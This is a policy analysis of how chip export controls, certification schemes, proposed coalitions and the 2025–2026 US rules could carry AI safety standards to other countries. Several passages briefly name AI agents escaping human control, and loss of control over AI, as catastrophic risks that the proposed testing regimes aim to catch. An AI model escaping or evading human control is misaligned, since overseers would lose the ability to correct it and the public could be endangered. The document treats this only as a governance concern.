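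All this assumes that a country cannot build frontier AI without the newest chips. Belfield admits that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, reduced the need for huge data centres. There is already some evidence of this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which faced severe restrictions on the chips it could buy but released a model in January 2025 that it claimed could rival leading closed systems.

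Smuggling is another way around the controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls do not themselves reveal who uses a chip after its sale, or whether a middleman has diverted it. Belfield replies that the incentive to smuggle already exists and that diversion has been fairly small. According to Gomes, one network that US authorities had broken up by December 2025 smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. That is probably several thousand chips, whereas Belfield thinks a frontier training run could use tens of millions by 2030. Smuggling on this scale would not put a country at the frontier, but it could support much dangerous work below it.

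### Paying countries to join

The threat of exclusion through certification gives countries a reason to comply with the rules, but not to welcome them. In *Chips for Peace*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) proposed offering them benefits as well. The name comes from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech to the United Nations about sharing nuclear technology while limiting its dangers.

Members would promise to regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep high-risk systems away from non-members. The safety rules would cover only risks of global catastrophe, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or AI agents escaping human control. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities before release. Models without any would fall outside the agreement, and each member could treat them as it liked. Governments would find developers by watching which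 companies use the most cloud computing.

Benefit-sharing means the states that gain most from AI pass some of the gain on to others. O'Keefe would make this an obligation and let the receiving countries choose the form. They might ask for subsidised use of frontier models, help adapting models to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, or cash. O'Keefe wants these countries to lead the drafting of this part of the agreement, because some people in the Global South feel that the IAEA's similar programmes have fallen short of their promises. Many countries have little AI infrastructure. Gomes cites a 2024 count that found public cloud regions, which are clusters of data centres open to paying customers, in only 39 countries, of which only 30 had regions with the processors that AI uses.

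If members hand over chips or model weights, a government could take them and then leave the agreement. Members could instead provide remote access to a model, which the supplier can switch off, but this leaves the receiving country dependent on foreigners. Many governments hope to escape that dependence by acquiring their own AI. O'Keefe accepts that the help must strengthen the countries that receive it without undermining the agreement if they defect, and treats how to design such help as an unsolved problem.

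Other designs give benefit-sharing less attention. Trager and colleagues would assign it to their certifying body or a separate organisation. Belfield would have the International AI Agency both spread the benefits of AI and police its risks, and mentions a French commission's idea for a "1% AI" mechanism to fund computing in developing countries.

Any such offer now has competition. O'Keefe warned in 2024 that China might offer technological aid with fewer conditions. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that governments at the World AI Conference agreed in July 2026 to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai.

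Under Chips for Peace, a central organisation would publish the standards that members negotiate, and each member would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts would inspect members, and members would review one another, as countries in the Financial Action Task Force do. The most powerful members would use intelligence and diplomacy to find and correct lapses. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

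The plan is weakest where it relies on members to regulate themselves. O'Keefe concedes that it works best if private companies build most frontier AI and governments police them in good faith. A government that sees AI as a military asset may regulate its leading companies leniently, or build the systems itself. Expulsion would be a poor remedy if the offender were the United States, because the other members depend on American chip designs and cloud services. O'Keefe proposes combining several kinds of checking with procedures that restrain the strongest members, and hopes this will be enough. O'Keefe also thinks a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the agreement unless the members admitted China.

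### A coalition of democracies

In June 2026, Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* made a broader proposal. O'Keefe and Belfield write mainly about preventing catastrophe, but Amodei also wants democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states in military and economic power. He is chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies and so has a commercial interest in keeping chips from them.

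Amodei starts with domestic rules for developers. Outside testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing. They would look for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that could speed up the other risks. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and developers would have to guard their model weights and report serious incidents. The coalition would coordinate these rules among its members.

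Members would also share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, help defend one another, and cooperate on issues such as unemployment and the approval of new medicines. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. Amodei suggests that the United States ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and limit government purchases of personal data for mass surveillance. A country with an excellent testing regime could therefore still fail to qualify if its police used AI for repression.

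Amodei's coalition would start with democracies and gradually admit other countries willing to meet its standards. Membership would become steadily more rewarding, and it would be "less and less attractive to be outside it". He also describes the coalition as coordination among sovereign states, with "each nation retaining full authority over its own affairs". The two statements are compatible in a narrow legal sense, because no member could pass laws for another country. But the pressure works only if governments change laws and practices they would otherwise have kept.

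It is unclear how much pressure a neutral country would face. Amodei writes in one place of denying the supply chain "to those outside" the coalition, and in another of denying chips "to adversaries". Many countries would be neither members nor adversaries. They would lose their supply of advanced chips under the first policy, but miss only the extra benefits of membership under the second. Amodei proposes no joint body that could settle this, write the common standards or judge applicants.

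The proposal's weakest assumption is that countries under pressure will join. They might instead turn to China or wait for chips to become easier to buy. Amodei answers that the coalition is worth building even if many countries never join, because it would put democracies in the best position to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments. This is a reasonable answer about military power but a poor one about safety, since a dangerous model built outside the coalition could still harm people inside it. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* also raises this objection.

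By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress had become too fast, and proposed three steps to slow it. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to do at once. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with governments helping where the law is an obstacle. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei adds that the steps need not follow strictly in this order. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned to the national legislation that would make such measures binding on developers.

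The September plan treats authoritarian governments as possible partners in a slowdown, a role the June essay hardly mentions. Denying them chips might give them a reason to negotiate, but it might also convince them that the coalition wants a slowdown mainly to keep its lead.

### One country, three offers

Arvania, a hypothetical country, holds elections but has no chip industry and no AI regulator. One of its companies wants 20,000 advanced chips to train a model in the national language, and Arvanian software firms plan to build that model into products for export. The country's police use AI to identify people at protests.

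Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, Arvania would have to create a regulator with power over the company, and international auditors would decide whether the regulator did its job. If Arvania had too few experts, it could ask the international body to monitor the company. The police cameras would affect certification only if the agreed standard covered them. If Arvania refused certification, participating states could withhold the chips and ban software built on its national model. Software built on a certified country's model would presumably still be allowed in, so Arvania's exporters could keep their customers by switching to such a model. Once certified, Arvania might in turn have to ban software built on an uncertified neighbour's model.

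Chips for Peace would ask for a similar regulator with a narrower job. The agreement would not restrict the national model if tests showed that it had no dangerous capabilities. Arvania would also have to secure any high-risk models it held and help keep advanced chips from non-members. In return, it could ask for help adapting an American model to its language, and might then have little need for a model of its own. If inspectors later found that the data centre was secretly training a dangerous model for a non-member, Arvania would risk losing future chips and access to foreign models, but it would still have the 20,000 chips already in the building.

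Amodei's coalition would require more of Arvania than a regulator. Arvania would also have to stop using AI against protesters and help deny chips to the coalition's adversaries, and it might have to contribute to the common defence. In return, it would get a secure supply of chips and protection from AI-powered attacks. If it refused, it might still be able to buy chips as a friendly outsider or might lose access to them altogether, depending on which version of the policy the members adopted.

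Arvania's protesters would probably prefer Amodei's terms, because the two narrower schemes would leave the cameras running. Its government would have more reason to fear Amodei's terms, since foreign states would judge its policing as well as its AI companies. A wider standard can do more good in a country like this, but it also gives the government more reasons to stay out.

### Putting the condition in the chip

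Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, considers the problem from the perspective of countries that cannot train their own frontier models. Gomes thinks denying them access drives AI use towards smuggled chips and foreign providers that nobody supervises. Gomes proposes selling chips more widely, with safeguards built in. Each chip would contain a tamper-resistant module that can prove facts about how the chip has been used without revealing the work itself, a process called attestation.

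Gomes suggests starting with a few rules that would not limit what a country may build. The hardware would keep a signed record of any training run above a set size. The most capable models would run only on hardware that can prove what it is running, to prevent unauthorised copies. Chips would also check in at intervals, and a chip that missed its deadline would lose some of its capability but not shut down. Regional attestation authorities would support the scheme in the Global South, alongside subsidised pilot projects in fields such as health and farming. Gomes wants a multilateral institution above these authorities, with functions like those of the IAEA.

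The condition applies to a machine rather than a government, so a country could buy chips without first creating an AI regulator. But whoever can weaken a chip remotely has more direct power over a foreign data centre than any treaty inspector has. The technology that Gomes favours allows different parties to hold this power, from the chip's owner to a group of states. If the US government held it alone, buyers would be installing chips that Washington could weaken against their wishes. Giving regional authorities a real say in when the power is used might ease buyers' fears.

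Gomes says the main difficulty is getting chipmakers and the states that host them to accept the modules. Gomes argues that manufacturers would prefer one international standard to many conflicting national ones and would gain access to more markets. This argument is more convincing for the companies than for the US government, which can already restrict exports without sharing its authority. The technology is also unfinished. Most secure computing environments still run on general-purpose processors, and AI chips ran AI models about twelve times faster in one set of tests that Gomes cites. Older chips without the modules would stay in use for years, but Gomes replies that rules for new products can gradually cover a whole market, as happened under the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that harm the ozone layer.

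### Threatening trade to slow China

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, focus on China alone. They want a pacing deal, in which the United States and China would both slow the development of frontier AI. They argue that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. About 18 months earlier, in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) had urged the two countries to work together. They still want cooperation but now think this will require a threat.

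The threat of lost trade works only if China would suffer more from it than from slower AI, and if China could not hurt the United States equally in return. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* gives reasons to doubt this. China controls roughly 70 per cent of the world's supply of rare earth minerals and has already restricted their export, and companies rerouted Chinese goods when the United States imposed tariffs on them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* also describes the Chinese government as unlikely to accept limits on its AI development. China did agree in 2024 that humans, not AI, would decide on the use of nuclear weapons, but that promise required little sacrifice.

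Goldstein and Salib address this reluctance by proposing a deal that would also bind the United States and would not make China's disadvantage permanent. Those terms make agreement more likely, but China would still have to believe the threat. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a conflict in US policy between making deals with China and strictly enforcing technology controls, and predicts a middle path. A government that wavers between the two will find it hard to make a convincing threat.

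The United States could instead offer to relax its chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued in May that the United States should reject any such deal, even though China had begun to invest more in AI safety. Goldstein and Salib's approach avoids giving up chips in advance, but it risks a trade war if China refuses.

### How the proposals compare

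| Proposal | What the standard covers | Who writes it | Who checks it | What outsiders lose | How they join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification, by Trager and colleagues | National oversight of civilian frontier AI | An international body with a mixed board | The same body, by auditing governments | Chips, and markets for goods containing their AI | Pass the audit and, later, enforce the trade bans |
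| Chips for Peace, by O'Keefe | Catastrophic risks, security, and controls on exports to non-members | Member states, by negotiation | Expert inspectors, other members and intelligence services | Frontier chips, cloud computing and models | Accept the duties; open to most states |
| Secure Chips Agreement, by Belfield | Safety and security of frontier AI, and chip tracking | An international agency, building on national rules | The agency, by remote monitoring and perhaps inspections | Large quantities of advanced chips | Have their regulation found compliant |
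| Coalition of democracies, by Amodei | Model testing, chip denial, safeguards against repression, defence and economic policy | Member governments | No joint body | Chips, on the wider reading, and the benefits of membership | Meet the members' standards; democracies first |
| Safety-conditioned exports, by Gomes | Records of large training runs, control of copies, regular check-ins | A multilateral institution | The hardware, with regional authorities | Nothing as countries, but chips that miss check-ins lose capability | Buy chips with built-in safeguards |
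| Trade throttling, by Goldstein and Salib | A mutual slowdown of frontier AI | The United States and China | The two governments, which would have to verify each other's compliance | Some of China's trade with the United States | China accepts the deal |

Jurisdictional certification, Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement come closest to regulation, because each has a general standard, someone to check whether countries meet it, and a loss that a country can reverse by complying. Trade throttling is a bargain with one government, although a slowdown by the two leading AI powers would affect every country that uses their models. Amodei's coalition could impose heavy losses. But without a body to decide who meets the standard, admission might depend on how much the members wanted a particular country, as India's exemption from the nuclear suppliers' rule did.

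Most of the proposals would bind the coalition's members as well as newcomers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further, proposing that export controls support a worldwide ceiling on the size of training runs. A ceiling treats all countries alike, but it restricts the leading ones most, and their consent is essential because they control the chips.

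It would also be hard for smaller members to hold the United States to a common standard. Belfield asks whether allies in a joint project to build frontier AI could withhold their chipmaking and talent if Washington tried to go ahead without them. This could slow an American project considerably, but Belfield doubts that the East Asian allies could risk it, because they rely on the United States for defence against China.

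## What do the controls in force require of other countries?

The United States has twice issued export rules that set conditions for data centres around the world, though no government has written a certification scheme or a coalition's charter into law. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have covered almost every country, but the government never enforced it. Its replacement, which took effect on 19 November 2026, concentrates on Chinese customers and on five countries where US officials think chips are likely to be diverted.

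### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) five days before leaving office. Under the rule, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a buyer in any country. Exceptions and quotas divided the world into three groups, which commentators called tiers.

The first group was the United States and 18 allies. Ten belonged to the European Union: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies based in these countries could get chips without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. China, Russia, Iran and the other arms-embargoed countries formed the last group, along with Macau, and could expect refusal. More than a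 hundred countries were in between, including India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland. The number of chips a buyer there could get depended on the route it used.

| Route for buyers in the middle group | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer each year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country allocation, shared by all other buyers, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National validated end user, per company in one country, by the end of 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

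A validated end user is a company that BIS has vetted in advance, so it does not need a licence for each shipment. A company with national status could eventually have held six times as many chips as all the ordinary buyers in its country combined. Universal status was open only to companies based in the United States or an allied country. It let them build in most of the world, but they could place no more than a quarter of their computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

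In return for validated status, a company had to meet American security standards for its data centres, covering networks, buildings, staff and suppliers. The cybersecurity benchmark was FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest level for unclassified cloud services. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 January 2026 as the date for the baseline security obligations, eight months later than for most of the rule. According to a White House fact sheet published with the rule, a country could double its allocation by signing an agreement that aligned its export controls and technology security with those of the United States.

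The Diffusion Rule set public standards for a whole class of countries and allowed outsiders who met them many more chips, which made it very different from an embargo. If the government had enforced it, the rule would have passed the tests for regulating foreign data centres more easily than anything CoCom did with the neutral states.

The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. Exporters would have needed a licence for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, though companies based in allied countries were largely exempt. A new foreign direct product rule extended the licence requirement to models trained abroad on chips made with US technology. Developers could have avoided the control by publishing their weights openly, because it covered only closed models.

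### Objections and repeal

Chip companies attacked the rule at once. The American industry's trade association, SIA (2025), called it a worldwide licensing regime with quotas for "a vast array of mainstream computing products" and rejected the government's assurance that most AI technology would be unaffected. The government had a point, because a university or a hospital could have bought 1,700 H100s a year without using any of its country's quota, so most users would never have noticed the caps. But the industry had a point too, because the caps restricted big data-centre projects, which place the largest orders.

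The allies left out of the first group also objected. They included 17 of the European Union's 27 members, so an operator in Warsaw would have faced a quota that its competitor in Berlin did not, although both are in the same single market. Two European commissioners protested on the day the Biden administration announced the rule, arguing that chip sales to the EU were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

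In May 2025, two days before most of the obligations were due to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by demoting them to second-tier status. But the text remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster says it was unclear during that period which parts still applied.

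Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever the chips are going. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that its promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule did not cover such sales. An exporter therefore needed a licence to sell the chips to a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company, though the subsidiary could rent them without one.

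The November 2026 rule formally abolished the worldwide licence requirement and most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, so the United States still claims jurisdiction over these chips almost everywhere, but it requires licences only for certain places, customers and uses.

### A licence to serve Chinese customers

The main new clause closes the gap that let companies rent access to chips that could not be shipped to them. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits on physical shipments. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

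Under the new clause, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an arms embargo. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. It will review licence applications case by case.

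"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s, which would fill 95 standard eight-chip servers. Fewer newer chips are needed to reach that limit. Nvidia's GB200 system, introduced in 2024, has a TPP of about 40,000 per processor, so 300 processors reach the limit and fill little more than four racks.

A cluster of 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations at 40 per cent of peak speed, a plausible rate for a large training run. However, DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a Chinese-market version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed, which 760 such chips could complete in five months. The threshold therefore leaves enough computing power for research and ordinary business use, but not for training on a scale close to that of the leading companies.

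Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold also applies to the combined total across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work over a network as a single whole. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Malaysia and 300 in Indonesia. Neither site alone reaches the threshold, but if the two are linked, the total is about 12.7 million TPP and the operator needs a licence. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Training one large model that way would be awkward, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but running a finished model for customers would be fairly easy. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up the total.

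An operator that bought chips to serve Thai banks and later wants to rent them to a Chinese company on this scale must get a licence first, even if it had no part in the original export. It cannot rely on the de minimis rule either. Operators that already served such customers when the rule appeared have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they risk being refused chips in future.

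BIS makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. The exception is valuable to Chinese shopping and social media companies, but an operator who relies on it presumably has to find out what its tenant is running as well as who the tenant is. That is more intrusive than checking a company register, and many cloud providers promise customers not to look at what they run.

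Foreign operators now face a restriction that American ones do not. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that this might worry Washington less partly because US agencies have more legal and practical means of gathering intelligence inside the country. Operators in countries such as Malaysia may find that explanation unconvincing if they lose tenants to American data centres.

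The legal basis is not fully settled either. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief on a bill in Congress, argues that US export controls do not clearly cover computing power rented through the cloud, and that Congress should explicitly give BIS this authority. The November rule avoids part of the problem by regulating the hardware and its use. But Morrison Foerster find "contestable assertions" in it about whether earlier deployments for Chinese tenants were lawful. If BIS took the strictest view, operators could face penalties for arrangements they had believed were legal.

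### Five more countries

The second clause depends on where the chips go. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company is involved. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule also restored earlier licence requirements for three existing country groups, whose members include China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

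Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from the new requirement for the five countries. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that the exemption depends on monthly reports. An American cloud company can thus equip a data centre near Kuala Lumpur without a licence, while a Malaysian company next door has to apply for one. The separate requirement for data centres that serve Chinese customers still applies to exempt companies.

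A plausible security reason for this difference is that US authorities can search, subpoena and prosecute an American parent company much more easily than a foreign one. But the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local rivals. A Malaysian operator that is equally careful would still have to come under American ownership to get the same treatment. In that respect the clause is less like a standard than the Diffusion Rule, which let foreign companies qualify for validated status through their own security measures.

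A third change affects chip designers. Factories and packaging firms that make advanced processors must presume that they are AI chips and need a licence, unless the designer is approved or there is other evidence. The November rule narrows how designers in countries that need a licence can overcome this presumption. A Singaporean start-up ordering an advanced chip from a factory in Taiwan may therefore have to satisfy US rules before the factory will deliver it, even if the chip is not meant for AI.

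### What counts as tolerating evasion?

Most clauses of the rule impose duties on companies, but one passage is addressed to governments. The Commerce Department will monitor "for countries that tolerate evasion" of the rule and consider consequences for them. The consequences listed by the Bureau of Industry and Security are import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, and a lower status for the country in the US export control system. Foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion could go on the Entity List or temporarily lose access to US exports.

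The warning does not define tolerance, and a government could read it in at least three ways. On the mildest reading, the government must not protect evaders, so it should let US officials visit data centres and not warn suspects. A stricter reading would also require it to enforce its existing laws, for example by prosecuting a dealer who lies on a customs form. On the strictest reading, it would have to pass new laws, for example to require a permit for moving AI chips out of the country or to make data centres disclose who owns their tenants.

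Only the last of these would deal with rentals. Renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company breaks US law if the operator has no licence, but it usually doesn't break the law of the country where the chips are located. Thai police cannot prosecute a Thai company for violating an American regulation. If the Commerce Department treats such rentals as evasion that Thailand tolerates, Thailand can avoid blame only by writing the American restriction into Thai law or informally pressuring its companies. Governments began responding to the rule within days, before anyone had told them which reading applies.

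The possible penalties include import restrictions, which could hit Thai car-part makers or Brazilian farmers who have never bought an AI chip and give them reason to lobby for stricter enforcement at home. A threat that large may work without being carried out. But it is a poor standard, because a government cannot tell in advance what would satisfy it. The Financial Action Task Force tells a listed country which defects to fix and how to get off the list. The warning specifies neither, so the Commerce Department can be strict with one country and lenient with another over the same conduct. The 1985 offer to countries outside CoCom was similar, because American negotiators decided what counted as comparable controls.

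### The first weeks

Companies reacted before BIS had decided on any licences under the rule's 90-day timetable. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

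These reports are early and partly second-hand, and some of the halted business may resume once companies have licences. They still suggest that companies changed their behaviour more than the rule required. A licence requirement with case-by-case review does not forbid deliveries to a Malaysian company with no Chinese tenants, but a supplier that fears a penalty may prefer not to deliver.

The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public had commented on it. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, after which BIS can choose whether to amend the text. As of early December, the deadlines in the original rule had not changed. Shipments already on their way on 19 November may arrive until 21 December, and data centres with existing Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027.

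### Security or safety?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 policy on sales to China itself, which covers Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips, also sets conditions. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, an exporter must certify enough supply for the American market, testing by a third party in the United States, and checks on customers and remote access. The laboratory tests the chip to confirm that it is no more powerful than the exporter claims. This is not a safety standard for AI, because nobody tests the models that a Chinese company trains on the chip.

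| Requirement | Rule | In force? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences and quotas for chips worldwide | Diffusion Rule, 2025 | No | Security |
| Secure networks, buildings and staff at data centres | Diffusion Rule, 2025 | No | Security |
| Licence for the weights of large closed models | Diffusion Rule, 2025 | No | Security |
| Checks on customers and remote users in China | January 2026 rule | Yes | Security |
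| Third-party testing of chips | January 2026 rule | Yes | Security |
| Enough chips left for American buyers | January 2026 rule | Yes | Neither; it protects domestic supply |
| Licence for data centres that serve Chinese companies | November 2026 rule | Yes | Security |
| Checks on who owns and controls customers | November 2026 rule | Yes | Security |
| Licence for chips sent to the five countries | November 2026 rule | Yes | Security |
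| Reports on chips for US-headquartered companies in the five countries | November 2026 rule | Yes | Security |
| Fewer ways to overcome the existing presumption that advanced processors are AI chips | November 2026 rule | Yes | Security |
| Governments must not tolerate evasion | November 2026 rule | A warning | Security |

None of the conditions in the table is a safety standard. The Dutch and Japanese licences for chipmaking machines do not set one either, because they also control who gets a technology, not how anyone builds a model with it. Under these controls, a Brazilian company that meets every condition in the table may train a model that helps people make nerve agents and release it without testing it.

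American officials were aware of the danger. One of the main reasons given for the Diffusion Rule was the risk that AI might help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. The rule also quoted President Biden's warning that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lack sufficient protections. Yet its remedy was to keep chips and weights away from certain people. The November rule also mentions weapons of mass destruction and has the same kind of remedy. Keeping a dangerous model from a hostile army reduces some risk, and a stolen model is harder to make safe than a guarded one, but such rules do nothing about accidents or misuse by an approved customer.

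BIS generally keeps individual licences confidential, so it could make model testing a condition of one without announcing it. The Carnegie Endowment noted in May that BIS already had the power to restrict foreign cloud services through conditions on chip exports but had not used it. A testing requirement could hardly work as a general standard, however, if other countries did not know of it.

### What safety standard could the controls carry?

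In early December 2026, the United States had no binding federal law on the safety of frontier AI, though members of Congress had introduced bills. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but a state cannot attach its law to a federal export licence. BIS therefore had no national safety standard to extend to buyers abroad.

BIS could write a testing requirement for licence holders itself. US export law allows controls for reasons of national security and foreign policy, and a test for whether a model helps to make biological weapons would fit those purposes fairly well. The government has also shown that it is willing to control models themselves. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* recounts how it used export controls in 2026 to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. But a testing requirement for licence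 holders would bind a Malaysian developer while its American competitors could still release what they liked. The nuclear suppliers imposed a similar double standard when they demanded comprehensive safeguards from most buyers but exempted the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. However, they could cite a treaty that most of those buyers had joined, and BIS would have no comparable treaty to cite.

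The United States could also borrow a standard, for example by making compliance with the European Union's AI Act a condition for a chip licence. The Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks. The Trump administration is unlikely to want this, given how often it has criticised European technology regulation. It might find the voluntary safety policies of American AI companies more acceptable, but these differ between companies, and the companies can change them.

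A safety condition would also have to reach the tenants of data centres. The licence usually concerns a chip supplier or a data centre operator, while the danger lies in a model that a tenant trains months later. The operator would need a contract that obliges the tenant to report large training runs and show test results, much like the reporting by cloud providers that Sastry and colleagues discussed. To comply with the November rule, operators must already learn who their tenants are, who owns them, and how much computing power they use. They can therefore tell which tenants are able to train a large model, but they have no American standard for judging whether the model is safe to release.

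## Does a coalition decide, or the United States alone?

BIS wrote the November 2026 rule, and no other government had to approve it. The word "coalition" fits this badly because it suggests states that decide together. But the United States depends on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to make its chips, and their governments could use this dependence to demand a say in the rules. So far they have done so mainly over chipmaking machines.

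### Pax Silica

The closest thing to a formal coalition is Pax Silica, a group led by the US State Department that aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other things AI depends on. Seven countries founded it in Washington on 12 December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. By then 35 countries had also signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI.

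*Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes the full text of the short founding declaration. The signatories "intend", "seek" and "encourage", but they do not promise to refuse anyone a licence. The declaration sets up no secretariat, voting procedure or list of goods to control, whereas CoCom's members agreed on their lists unanimously. It also does not require safety testing of AI models.

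The signatories mention export controls only indirectly, when they recognise that they should help one another enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technologies. The word "respective" implies that each government keeps its own policy. But US controls on AI chips reach much further than anyone else's, so cooperating on enforcement would mostly mean helping the United States enforce its own.

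The signatories also promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology. They list "frontier foundation models" as well as chips among the parts of the supply chain. They do not define a trusted partner, and no supplier has to consult a partner before cutting it off.

Amodei's proposed coalition would begin with democracies, but several members of Pax Silica are not democracies. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, became the eighth and ninth signatories in January 2026 (Hudson Institute, 2026), and Kazakhstan signed in June. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, classes all three as not free and two other members, Singapore and India, as partly free. The Gulf states offer cheap energy for data centres and money to invest, so the US government seems to choose members for what they add to the supply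 chain. The governments that hold the main chokepoints fit the description "liberal states" much better than Pax Silica's members do as a group.

Two of those governments are only loosely attached to the group. Taiwan attended the founding summit as a guest and has not signed. The Netherlands took part from December 2025 as a non-signatory partner.

The European Union also began as a guest, then joined in June 2026 after some argument. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted the EU to show a united front towards Washington, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. France and several others worried about losing autonomy over export controls and the screening of foreign investment. The European Commission reassured them that the declaration was "not legally binding" and would not affect the EU's export control law, according to Agence Europe's *EU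 Member States set to authorise Commission*. The Commission also planned to ask the United States to confirm that the EU could buy advanced chips without export restrictions, a smaller request than asking for a share in writing the American rules.

Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) criticizes the EU for binding itself to the Pax Silica declaration without a debate in the European Parliament or a published impact assessment. "Binding" is too strong a word for a declaration with no legal force. The complaint about scrutiny is fairer, because governments can coordinate their export policies for years on the basis of a political statement that no parliament has voted on. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents signing as a contribution to the EU's own "tech sovereignty".

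A government can belong to Pax Silica and still refuse American requests. In May 2026 the head of the Philippine agency developing a Pax Silica industrial zone said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under US law and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity. The official said the Philippine government had refused. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, denied having sought immunity.

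### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the seven founders, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. One of its aims was to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026).

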